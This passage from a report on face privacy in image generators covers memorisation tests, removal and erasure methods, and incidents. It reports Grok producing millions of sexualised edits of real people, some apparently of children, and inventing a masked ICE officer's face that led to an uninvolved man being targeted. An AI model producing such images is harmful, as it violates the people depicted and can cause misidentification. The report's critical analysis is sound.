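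Pictures without a face can also mislead anyone who rebuilds the test. The researchers' software replaced each one with a black image, and four black images have zero dispersion, which looks like perfect memory. They excluded every name that produced even one picture without a face.

### Results for public figures

The correlation between fame and reference similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the four models. The models also differed on individual people. For the actress Casey Wilson, both SDXL models scored above 0.37 on reference similarity, while both Flux models scored below 0.07. Some users suspect that Flux's developers removed names from its training captions.

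Dispersion and centroid similarity together accounted for 58% of the variation in reference similarity on SDXL-Base and between 33% and 44% on the other models. Dispersion accounted for most of that 58% but contributed much less on the distilled models, probably because their pictures vary less whatever the name.

Alper and colleagues used the two scores to separate real names from altered ones. They report the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random real name above a random altered one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 for SDXL-Base and between 0.77 and 0.79 for the other three models. For the more famous half of the names, it rose to between 0.84 and 0.95. For the least famous tenth, it was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to guessing.

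The researchers take this last result to mean that the models have not learned the faces of obscure people, and for most of these people that is probably right. But a few exceptions would barely change the AUC. If a model had perfectly memorised one in twenty of these people and none of the others, the AUC would be about 0.525, which nobody could distinguish from 0.5 with only about 127 names in the group.

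The researchers also asked crowdworkers to rate how closely SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled their photographs. The correlation between these ratings and reference similarity was 0.56 overall, but 0.74 for White people, 0.72 for Hispanic people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. These groups are small, so the figures are rough, but face matchers are known to be less accurate for some groups than for others. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a name doesn't bring up the right face for an Asian woman than for a White man.

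### What the test can tell a private person

Everyone in NAMESAKES has a Wikipedia page, so applying the results to the clerk means extrapolating beyond the least famous people in the set. The trend suggests that her name will bring up an invented face, which is a sensible default. But page views are only a proxy for the number of captioned photographs, which is what matters. A model might have learned the face of the estate agent with hundreds of advertisements, even though she has no Wikipedia page.

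Namesakes further complicate the test. Alper and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan, the name of both a basketball player and a machine learning researcher. A private person with that name would get a very low dispersion because the model has learned a face for the name, but the face would not be his. Conversely, if a model learned two people under one name and alternated between them, the dispersion would be high even though the model could draw both.

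Alper and colleagues advise against treating the scores as conclusive for a single name. A tester who wants to use them anyway should generate perhaps 20 images for the clerk's name and 20 for each of a dozen altered versions of it, on the same model. If the images for her name are clearly less dispersed than those for every altered version, the tester should then compare the faces with a photograph of her. A clerk testing her own name can skip dispersion and calculate the reference similarity straight away. The tester should also try adding her employer or town to the prompt, since the captions of her photographs may have included them.

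On a commercial service, the tester should count refusals separately, because a blocked request doesn't show whether the model can draw the person. Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, although those prompts mostly concerned race, religion and professions.

### Tests that need her photograph or the model itself

Other researchers use *identity inference*, which tests whether any pictures of a person were in the training data. Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, added noise to several photographs of one person and had the model restore them. They measured the average error $\mu$ and its variation $\sigma$ over the restoration steps and combined them into the score $e^{-(\mu+\sigma)}$. They took a score of at least 0.5 (a $\mu+\sigma$ of at most about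 0.69) as evidence that the person was in the training data.

With eight photographs per person, the test was right 92% of the time in the best case, a model trained on 4,500 people from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. It was right 78% of the time for the same type of model trained on 8,000 people from the celebrity dataset CelebA. These models are much smaller than commercial generators, and the tester needs full access to them. They take no text, so the test cannot show what would happen if someone typed the person's name.

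Several other studies examine CLIP, the network used to find duplicate pictures in the previous section. CLIP also scores how well a caption fits a picture, and some image generators use its text encoder to process prompts. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to match up to 30 photographs of a person to one of 1,000 names, with 21 caption templates such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If CLIP matched most of the photographs to the right name with at least one template, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

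Among people with only 25 to 50 pictures in a training set of 400 million, the test found three in five. In a much smaller set of 2.8 million pictures, it found 24.9% of those who appeared only once. All of them were actors, because the researchers avoided testing private individuals for privacy reasons. The test works with far fewer pictures than the several hundred Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a face, because picking a name from a list is much easier than drawing someone. A weak association is enough to put the right name ahead of 999 others.

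The original study reported no false alarms on the large training set, but it had only eight people outside that set to test on. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, repeated the test with about 1,000 such people. With 1% false alarms allowed, the test found 45% to 55% of those who were in the data. They argue that when the list of names is too short, CLIP can pick the right name by race alone if only one name fits the person's apparent origin. With about a million names from Wikipedia, the test found 53% to 61%.

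The researchers also reversed the test, giving CLIP photographs of a person and having it find the unknown name. With several hundred photographs per person, the most exposed of seven models identified about a third of some 8,000 people, with 99.5% of its answers correct. With ten photographs each, it identified 19%. Two of the seven models had been trained on DataComp pictures with blurred faces, and both could still be used to find names. When the researchers cropped the test photographs tightly to the face, the share of people identified by one of these two models fell from 36% to 2%, this time with 95% of the answers correct. That model apparently relied on hair and surroundings as well as the face.

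All these tests send the person's photograph to a model that may never have seen her before, which *TUNI* (Li, Cheng and Jia, 2024) identifies as a privacy risk in itself. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the name. The test starts from random noise and adjusts it until CLIP scores it as a good match for the name, then repeats this from new noise. It compares how much the results vary, and how well they fit the name, with the same measurements for gibberish names. With one photograph per celebrity in the training data, the test was right 92% of the time for one CLIP design and 68% for another, where guessing would give 50%. It requires the model's weights, so an outsider cannot run it on a closed service.

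Cheng and colleagues also tested CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound, on 3,000 speakers from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. This is one of the few results mostly about private people. With one clip per speaker, the test was right 82% of the time. But the captions contained ID numbers, ages and backgrounds that a language model had made up, so it is unclear how well the test would work with ordinary names. CLAP also only matches sounds to text and cannot generate anyone's voice.

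| Test | What the tester needs | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference similarity (Alper and colleagues) | Her name, one photograph, and the ability to generate images | Her name brings up her face |
| Dispersion and centroid similarity (Alper and colleagues) | Her name, other names to compare, and the ability to generate images | Her name brings up one distinctive face, possibly a namesake's |
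| Restoring noisy photographs (Vora and colleagues) | Several photographs and full access to the model | Pictures of her were in the training data |
| Choosing among names (Hintersdorf and colleagues) | Photographs, her name, many other names, and CLIP's scores | CLIP links her name to her face |
| Matching noise to a name (Cheng and colleagues) | Her name and the weights of a model like CLIP | Her name was in the training captions |

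### An invented face under a real name

Suppose the man in the clerk's department has no photograph of her. He types her full name, her employer and a description of a drunk woman at a desk. The generator produces a picture of an invented woman, and he posts it with the clerk's name under it. Her colleagues can see that it is someone else, but a recruiter who searches for her name, or a supplier who knows her only from emails, has no face to compare it with.

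The picture is not a likeness of her, but if the model infers the right sex and origin from her name, the fake is more convincing because it fits everything a stranger is likely to know about her.

No resemblance test will catch this. The clerk's reference similarity will be near zero and the dispersion high, as expected when a model has not memorised her face. A face matcher will find no match between the output and her real photograph. Removing her face from the model would not help, because the model never learned it.

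A safeguard has to look at the request instead. A name alone is weak evidence that the user means a real person, since novelists give their characters ordinary names and thousands of women may share the clerk's. Her full name and employer together are much stronger evidence, and the company has both before it generates anything.

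## Removing what the model should not remember

A developer can reduce what a model holds about real people, though no removal method stops a model from inventing a face and attaching the clerk's name to it. The developer can act before training, during training, at generation or afterwards. Early measures cover everyone in the data, including people who don't know they are in it. But these measures have to be in place before an expensive training run, which few companies will repeat to fix a problem found later.

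### Before training

Models mostly reproduce pictures that recur in the training data, so the obvious first step is to keep only one copy of each. The developer can find near-copies with CLIP and delete the extras, which takes some computing time and reduces quality only slightly. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 and trained a new model on the rest. The number of training pictures they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986. This gain is modest, but it may be larger for web collections, where some pictures have hundreds of copies. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lower memorisation of newer models to better curated and deduplicated data, but other things also changed between model generations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of deduplication. Deduplication also tends to miss pictures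 that show the same person with small changes, such as a catalogue model in the same pose in forty different T-shirts.

Blurring removes the face itself, but her colleagues might still recognise the clerk by her hair and the window behind her. The program that blurred CommonPool also caught at most 97% of the pictures with a face, according to Hong and colleagues' counts. Blurring has a serious drawback for a company that sells portraits, because a generator trained on blurred faces will presumably draw blurred faces.

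Taking names out of captions takes less work. A program replaces each name with "a woman" or "a man", which breaks the link between name and face and removes the rare word that can make a single photograph easy to recall. It also stops users from asking for a politician by name. Flux's developers are suspected of having done this, but nobody outside the company can confirm it, so the evidence is thin. A model trained without names can still memorise a photograph that appears often enough in its training data.

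Filtering personal data means searching pictures and captions for documents, addresses and identity numbers, and deleting what turns up. Hong and colleagues had to sort out false alarms by eye, but a developer could delete them with little loss of data, because all the candidate résumés they found, real or not, made up only 0.03% of their sample. Such software would miss a staff portrait captioned with a first name and a department, because it contains nothing that looks like a document or a number.

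### During training

A larger training set delays memorisation, so a developer can stop training before it starts. The developer holds back some pictures and compares the model's error on these with its error on the training pictures. A growing gap means the model has begun to memorise. With a few thousand staff portraits, this may happen before the model's pictures are good enough to use. The average gap can also mislead, because a heavily duplicated portrait may be memorised long before the rest. For such cases, *Broken Memories* (2026) describes methods that detect signs of memorisation during training, such as a caption with an unusually strong effect, and drop the batches that show them.

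*Differential privacy* is the only measure here with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure $M$ has it if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one picture and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\varepsilon$ is small, training gives nearly the same model with or without the clerk's photograph, so the model can't depend on it much. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, her photograph can make an outcome at most 1.65 times as likely. At $\varepsilon=10$ the factor is about 22,000, which promises very little, although the real leakage may be far below the bound.

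Developers usually get this guarantee by changing the training step. The program computes an adjustment to the model from each picture, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides whatever influence a single picture still has, but it also hides fine detail. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) names human faces as an example of pictures that are badly degraded.

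*RAPID* (2025) reports results for celebrity faces of 32 by 32 pixels at the lax setting of $\varepsilon=10$. Its method scored 37.3 on FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Two earlier methods scored about 46 and 77. At the strict setting of $\varepsilon=0.5$, *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) found that ordinary differential privacy produced bedroom pictures with severe colour distortion. A variant that treats a blurred version of each photograph as public and protects only the rest scored 42.4, compared with 26.5 without any privacy protection. This variant is less suitable for pictures of people, because a blurred portrait with a caption may be enough for the clerk's colleagues to recognise the clerk.

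The guarantee also covers only one picture, and the clerk may appear in many. If $k$ pictures show her, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ (leaving $\delta$ aside), so 20 pictures at $\varepsilon=0.5$ give the same weak bound as one picture at $\varepsilon=10$. To protect each person, the developer would have to group the training set by person, which means running a face matcher on everyone in it.

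### At generation

A company with a finished model can try to catch memorised pictures as they form. Most generators estimate the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and then exaggerate the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+w\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)\big)$$

For a memorised prompt, the difference in brackets tends to be unusually large, because the prompt steers the picture towards one particular photograph. A company can therefore flag such a prompt without the training data or a list of people to protect.

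*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traced this pull to a small part of the network. The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers, each with several *attention heads*, units that determine which words matter for which part of the picture. The method weakens a few of these heads in three steps.

1. **Score the heads.** At the start of generation, the program compares each head's attention map with the prompt, $A^c$, and without it, $A^u$. The score is $1-\cos(A^c,A^u)$, so a high score means that the prompt changes the head's behaviour a great deal.
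2. **Pick the highest.** In each of the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers, it selects the three heads with the highest scores (four heads for Stable Diffusion 2.0).
3. **Subtract the prompt's effect.** If $H^c$ and $H^u$ are a head's outputs with and without the prompt, then $R=H^c-H^u$ is what the prompt added. The program replaces $H^c$ with
$$H^c-\frac{\langle H^c,R\rangle}{\|R\|^2}\,R,$$
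which removes the part of the output that points in the direction of $R$ and keeps the rest.

The researchers tried this on 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training pictures. The average copy-detection score fell from 0.51 to 0.16 (the usual threshold for a copy is 0.7), while the score for how well the pictures fitted their prompts fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Damping all 16 layers lowered the copy-detection score further, to 0.07, but the prompt score dropped to 0.17, so users would often not get what they asked for. Generating 500 samples took 1,115 seconds, compared with 1,090 to 5,420 for six other methods. The method also outperformed competing methods on a model fine-tuned on only 2,500 pictures, which is closer to the hospital's situation than to a web-scale generator's.

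The test pictures were not chosen for showing people, and a new scene with the same woman's face could well count as a success. The photograph also stays in the weights, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* acknowledges that this is true of the whole family of methods. That is tolerable when the model runs on a company's own servers, but anyone who runs it on their own computer can switch the damping off.

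### After training

A developer that finds a memorised photograph in its tests can try to remove it from the finished model. Some methods set the few weights that seem responsible to zero. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that this mostly hides the photograph. Stable Diffusion 1.4 largely stopped returning memorised pictures for their original captions, but the researchers could still extract most of them by other means. Further training the whole network to block those other means as well worked better.

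Erasing an identity from a model protects only the person who requests it, whereas the measures described so far also protect people who never ask, because the developer doesn't need to know who they are.

Text-to-image models never learned to draw most private people, so for them there is also nothing to erase. The clerk can usefully ask instead that a portrait generator stop copying her face from photographs. *IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) does this for generators in which a network called an image encoder turns the supplied photograph into a list of numbers, $z$, and a diffusion model draws from that list. It retrains the encoder and leaves the diffusion model unchanged.

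1. **Swap the face.** Face-swapping software puts someone else's face into one photograph of the person and leaves the rest as it was.
2. **Find the numbers that carry identity.** The encoder processes both photographs, giving $z$ and $z_f$. Since only the face differs, the numbers that changed most should describe it. The method marks the top 40% in a mask $\mathcal{M}$ of ones and zeros.
3. **Set a false target.** It moves the marked numbers far from their old values, to $\tilde z=z+100\,\mathcal{M}\odot(z-z_f)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
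4. **Retrain.** The encoder learns to give $\tilde z$ for her photograph and to give unchanged lists for other people's. For one person this takes 1,000 training steps.

After the erasure, faces generated from the photograph used in training had a similarity of 0.01 to the person in it. The similarity was 0.15 for other photographs of the same person and 0.55 for people whose faces the model was meant to keep. The 0.15 matters more than the 0.01, because the man in the clerk's department may not have the photograph she sent in. When 54 participants compared pictures from before and after the erasure, they took them for the same person 7% of the time, against 28% for an earlier method. The retrained encoder also worked in a second generator, PhotoMaker, without further training.

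When the researchers erased five people at once, unseen photographs still scored 0.15 and the participants' figure rose to 12.5%. Other people's faces still scored 0.53. A simpler version, which changed all the generator's weights instead of only the marked 40%, lowered the score for other people's faces to 0.01, so the generator could no longer copy anyone's face.

### Whether the face comes back

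Rewording the prompt matters for a model that links a name to a face, but matters little when the face comes from a photograph. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) found that erased celebrities mostly stayed erased under rephrased prompts, with some failures for Donald Trump. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and suppresses a named person's features in the text encoder at generation. The signal that triggers this suppression was 63% as strong for "CEO of Tesla" as for Elon Musk's own name, so the method also covers some descriptions, though less firmly.

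A model without a photo encoder can still recover a face from a photograph. Editing tools often turn a picture back into noise and generate from there, and that noise retains information about the picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) proposes testing erased models this way, with prompts that range from empty to naming the target. Developers who test only with text miss the problem a private individual is most likely to face.

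Erasure is weakest against fine-tuning, which can bring a concept back even when nobody intends it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion with seven methods and then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog. The share of test prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24% with one widely used method and from 0% to 6% with the researchers' own. Training on the erased concept itself can restore it quickly. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), 100 steps of training on Van Gogh pictures restored his style in five of six erased models. Neither test used faces, and *IREU* includes no test after fine-tuning. But a person with 20 photographs of the clerk can teach her face to a model that never knew it, so erasure can't be expected to stop him.

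### Whether other faces suffer

Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, erased 50 celebrities, one at a time, from a generator that works from face embeddings. Their method redirects each person's embedding to another identity, the anchor. Similarity to the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while similarity for everyone else fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. A rival method erased its targets equally well but reduced similarity for other people to 0.44. In the same face data, a person's nearest lookalike typically scored about 0.25, so 0.31 is close to what a different person would get.

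The anchors came from the same celebrity photographs. Using real faces as anchors would be a mistake for private people, because requests for the clerk's face would start to return something like another real woman's. An invented face would work equally well if it is a suitable distance from the clerk's.

The faces most at risk are those close to the erased one. Shivam and colleagues checked related celebrities, such as Joe Biden when they suppressed Barack Obama. After suppression, the suppressed people's faces had a similarity of 0.16 to what the model drew before, while the related people's faces had a similarity of 0.76. General picture quality hardly changed. But they chose the related people partly for their profession, so the tests are weak evidence of what would happen to relatives such as the clerk's sister.

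### When private people ask

A company can find enough photographs of an actress on the web to erase her and check the result without her help, but the clerk has to supply her own. *IREU* needs one photograph to erase her, but the check needs others that the method has not used, and *PIU* had about 15 per person. The company also has to make sure that the photographs show the person asking, and it ends up with a collection of photographs of people who wanted to be erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the company publishes the edited model, comparing it with the original can reveal what was erased, which could include the names of those who asked.

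Requests also arrive one after another, and each edit disturbs the previous ones. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the damage to weights drifting further with every edit and to edits interfering with related content. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities in sequence, then tested the model on 100 others it should have kept. A classifier recognised 70.6% of the pictures of this second group before the edits, and none after edits with four of the existing methods. Each edit protects a fixed list of other content, and the small changes outside that list add up. Their method limits this build-up, and the classifier still recognised 65.9% of the pictures.

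Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted celebrity portraits from a face generator one at a time, up to 300 in a row. They counted the portraits that the model stopped reproducing right after deletion but reproduced again at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Back after 50 requests | Back after 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
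| LASTING (the researchers' own) | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| SISS | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| FU | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 49.8% |
| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 52.3% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 53.9% |

The later deletions alone brought back the portraits deleted earlier, without any further training on them. A popular service could receive thousands of deletion requests, and the table gives little reason to trust a method at that scale because it passed a test with 50. After each new batch, the company would have to retest everyone it had already erased, which would require keeping their photographs.

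## Handling photographs of real people supplied with a request

Most private individuals will never ask a company to delete their likeness. When a user supplies a photograph of one of them, the company has a few seconds to decide what the user may do with it.

### How a model keeps a face it has never seen

In a typical diffusion model that accepts reference images, an encoder divides the photograph into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which the network receives with the prompt. The network's attention layers let each part of the new picture draw on the relevant parts of the photograph, so the left eye in the new picture is based mostly on the left eye in the photograph. An autoregressive generator can instead treat the photograph as the beginning of a sequence and the new picture as its continuation.

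During training, the developer supplies many pairs of pictures, such as two photographs of one person with a description of the second. The network makes the smallest errors when it copies the face from the first, so it learns to carry over whatever face it receives. Its weights don't change when it receives the clerk's photograph, and it processes her face the same way it would an actress's.

*AnyPhoto* (2026) tested how well a model could reproduce little-known people from a supplied photograph, in pictures of one to four people. None of them appeared in the training data. The generated faces had a similarity of 0.59 to the supplied photograph and 0.42 to another real photograph of the same person. The model copied the supplied photograph better than it captured the person, but photographs of two different people rarely score as high as 0.42.

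Commercial generators do better. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, tested several on about 300 people. They gave each generator one clear photograph and a description of a new scene, then compared the generated face's embedding $v$ with the average of the embeddings of several real photographs $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$s_{\text{id}}=\cos\left(v,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(r_i)\right)$$

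Here $f$ is the network that turns a face into an embedding. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.64 in new scenes and 0.68 when it edited an existing photograph. Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 0.50 and 0.62. Ren and colleagues work for a company that sells its own method of preserving faces, which came first in their tests. They had no reason to inflate competitors' scores, so those scores are unlikely to be too high.

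The celebrities that Stable Diffusion imitated best from their names alone averaged about 0.5 in Verma and colleagues' tests. The two scales differ, because comparing a face with an average of photographs raises the score. If ten photographs have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and to the generated face, the score against their average is 0.75. Even with a generous allowance for this, one photograph of a private person produces about as good a likeness as names used to produce only for heavily photographed people. A list of blocked names does not prevent this, because the user can write "this woman" instead.

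The likeness weakens when the face is small and when a picture is edited repeatedly. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 for large faces to 0.56 for faces less than a tenth of the picture's height, and from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits. A score of 0.53 still indicates the same person, but errors build up with each edit, so a company that wants to identify the person in an edited picture should compare it with the first photograph in the conversation.

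Ren and colleagues also had people judge the pictures, using only raters who knew the person shown. They argue that strangers can compare a picture with a photograph but miss the small features by which friends recognise someone. The study covered ten people and about 1,000 comparisons, and the raters judged picture quality as well as likeness. A company that tests likeness only with strangers may misjudge how a picture will look to people in the clerk's department.

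### Uploaded, fetched or found

Users upload most of the photographs a generator receives. Uploads may include a staff newsletter, a screenshot from a social network or a snapshot of a stranger on a train.

A service can also fetch photographs without the user uploading them. Grok works from pictures already in a thread on X, and Meta briefly let users pull in photographs from other people's Instagram accounts. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* describes how Google's Gemini app can generate images of people close to the user from the user's photo library, if the user grants access. When a user tags an account, the company knows whose it is and could ask the holder first, but with a photo library it knows only who owns the pictures. The owner's permission doesn't mean that other people in them, such as an ex-wife, have agreed.

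A model with web access could find a photograph that the user doesn't have. Until now, a man who typed the clerk's name and employer would have got an invented face. A generator that can search the web for pictures might find her on the staff page and copy her real one. Google has blocked this for Nano Banana 2. The model can look up reference pictures of churches or butterflies, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that this image search does not work for people. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can bring live web search data into a picture, but gives no separate rule for photographs of people found this way. Google's rule seems right for private people. It is only a small inconvenience to honest users, because someone who has the clerk's permission can ask her for a photograph.

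### Grok on X

xAI, the company that makes Grok, gave the chatbot image editing on X in December 2025. Anyone could reply to a post with a photograph in it, tag Grok and describe a change, and Grok would post the result in the same thread. As Fontana and colleagues point out, making and spreading such a fake used to take four steps. The user had to find a capable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did all of this, and the company's own account published the result.

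On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the eleven days from 29 December. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Across all the images, that implies about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Sampling error barely affects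 the first estimate, but the second is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center defined sexualized images broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the definition covers photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and images with sexual fluids. The analysts did not look at the prompts, so the total includes altered photographs of real people, images of people Grok invented from text descriptions, and any pictures users requested of themselves. The Center named several celebrities among the people shown, but its total does not separate them from private people.

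Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also covers men and children and a slightly longer period. The Times reporters found that the women included influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as people who appeared to be everyday users of X, but did not say how many were in each group.

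xAI responded in two stages. On 9 January (8 January by the Times's account) it limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The number of images fell sharply, but a subscriber could still undress a colleague. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis", for paying users too. The German broadcaster DW also quotes X as saying that it would block the generation of such pictures wherever they were illegal.

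Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website, which continued to make sexual images in private. On X, Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, including an edited selfie that a girl had taken before school. Even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct web address.

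Fontana and colleagues collected their data after both restrictions, from 19 February to 27 March. Among 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, they confirmed 1,526 (3.05%) in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. The drop from 65% to 3% overstates the restrictions' effect, because the researchers counted only explicit requests about real people, while the Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear.

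Only 5.2% of the 1,526 conversations involved swimwear, so a rule about bikinis would miss most of the requests. In 60.4% the user asked for more revealing clothing, and in 14.7% for a different or more transparent fabric. Another 28.4% involved a particular costume, which the user often supplied as a second picture, so the text of the request might contain nothing suspicious. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Nobody has a matching breakdown for early January, so it is unclear whether users adapted to the new rule.

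Of the 839 users who made these requests, 170 did so more than once, and they accounted for 56.2% of the cases. If X had suspended each of them after the second confirmed case, it would have prevented about a third of all the cases, even without improving its image filter, assuming they didn't open new accounts.

### Muse Image and the public Instagram account

Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI chatbot, on 7 July 2026. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and generate pictures of that person. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that Meta did not notify the people depicted and that anyone who objected had to opt out.

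Meta pointed to protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people, but its critics objected to the use of people's faces even in harmless pictures. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA wanted documented consent before anyone used a likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. It called anything short of a clear opt-in unacceptable, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after the launch, and conceded in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark".

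An opt-out protects people who hear about it in time. Actors had a union that sent them instructions, but the clerk, who has a public account full of holiday pictures, would have had to see the news that week. Her pictures also show her sister, who may have no Instagram account and so no way to opt out.

Since the withdrawal, Meta no longer supplies other people's faces, but a user can still save a picture from a public account and upload it to Muse Image. The upload has to pass whatever checks Meta applies.

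### A face invented under a mask

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of the US immigration agency ICE shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. X users uploaded frames from bystanders' video and asked Grok to remove his mask. Grok made up the part of the face that the mask covered. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, quotes Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at Berkeley, as writing that this kind of enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", so the picture can be clear without identifying the man.

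A name soon circulated with the picture, though nobody established where it came from. At least two uninvolved men had that name: the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* and a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who had never been to Minnesota. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) found that the gun shop owner did resemble the generated face, although he told a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair. Strangers attacked his Facebook page. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

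The gun-shop owner had no connection to the photograph that the users supplied. Since Grok had no information about him, the resemblance was a coincidence, but a real crime scene and a matching name made his situation much worse. Neither checking the uploaded picture for his face nor asking the officer for consent would have helped him.

A company can prevent this kind of harm by refusing to reveal a real person's face when a mask, a blur or poor lighting hides it. If a user asks to remove the mask from a stranger in a news video, the model can only invent a face, because the image does not contain the real one. The request can look harmless in isolation, since the user might be editing a picture from his own costume party. Restoring old or blurred photographs also requires the model to invent details. Ren and colleagues found that the blurrier the input, the less the restored face resembled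 the real one.

### Four ways to control uploads

A company can refuse all photographs of people if it has a classifier that recognises them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) includes a test of one. The classifier caught 99% of about 2,000 pictures containing a photorealistic person, and about one in ten of the pictures it flagged did not contain one. It was worse at telling adults from children, recognising 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. A ban on photographs of people therefore works fairly well technically, but it also prevents users from restoring a wedding photograph or trying out a new haircut.

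A company can instead let users depict only themselves. It asks the user for a selfie and runs a *live check*, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, typically by asking for a movement that a printed photograph can't make. It then compares the selfie with the uploaded face. This stops the man in the clerk's department, but it also stops a woman who wants to put her late father on a birthday card. The company also has to handle sensitive face data for every user and decide how closely the selfie must match the upload.

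Consent is more flexible when the person shown records it herself, because she enrols her own face, decides who may use it, and can withdraw. Ren and colleagues list consent, access control, revocation and deletion among the things a system that stores faces should provide. But agreeing to be shown on a surfboard does not mean she has agreed to be shown drunk, so the company still has to limit what others can make.

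The last option is to accept any photograph and restrict what can be generated from it. Most general image services now work this way. This approach allows nearly all the harmless uses, but the company judges pictures without knowing whether the person in them agreed.

| Control | Where it has applied | Does it stop the vodka picture? | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photographs of people | Sora 2 at launch, for ordinary uploads | Yes, unless the classifier misses her face | Anyone editing a family picture |
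| Own face only | Sora 2, for a user's scan of himself | Yes, unless he defeats the check | People with a friend's or relative's permission |
| Consent from the person shown | Sora 2, for faces that users shared | Yes, unless she has opened her face to him | People who cannot enrol, such as the dead |
| Any photograph, limits on content | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | Only if the filter treats the scene as a violation | Users whose harmless request the filter misreads |

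The first three controls also meet Kirkpatrick's objection to using the clerk's face without her permission. Content limits address the harm but not the lack of permission.

### OpenAI's choices from 2025 to 2026

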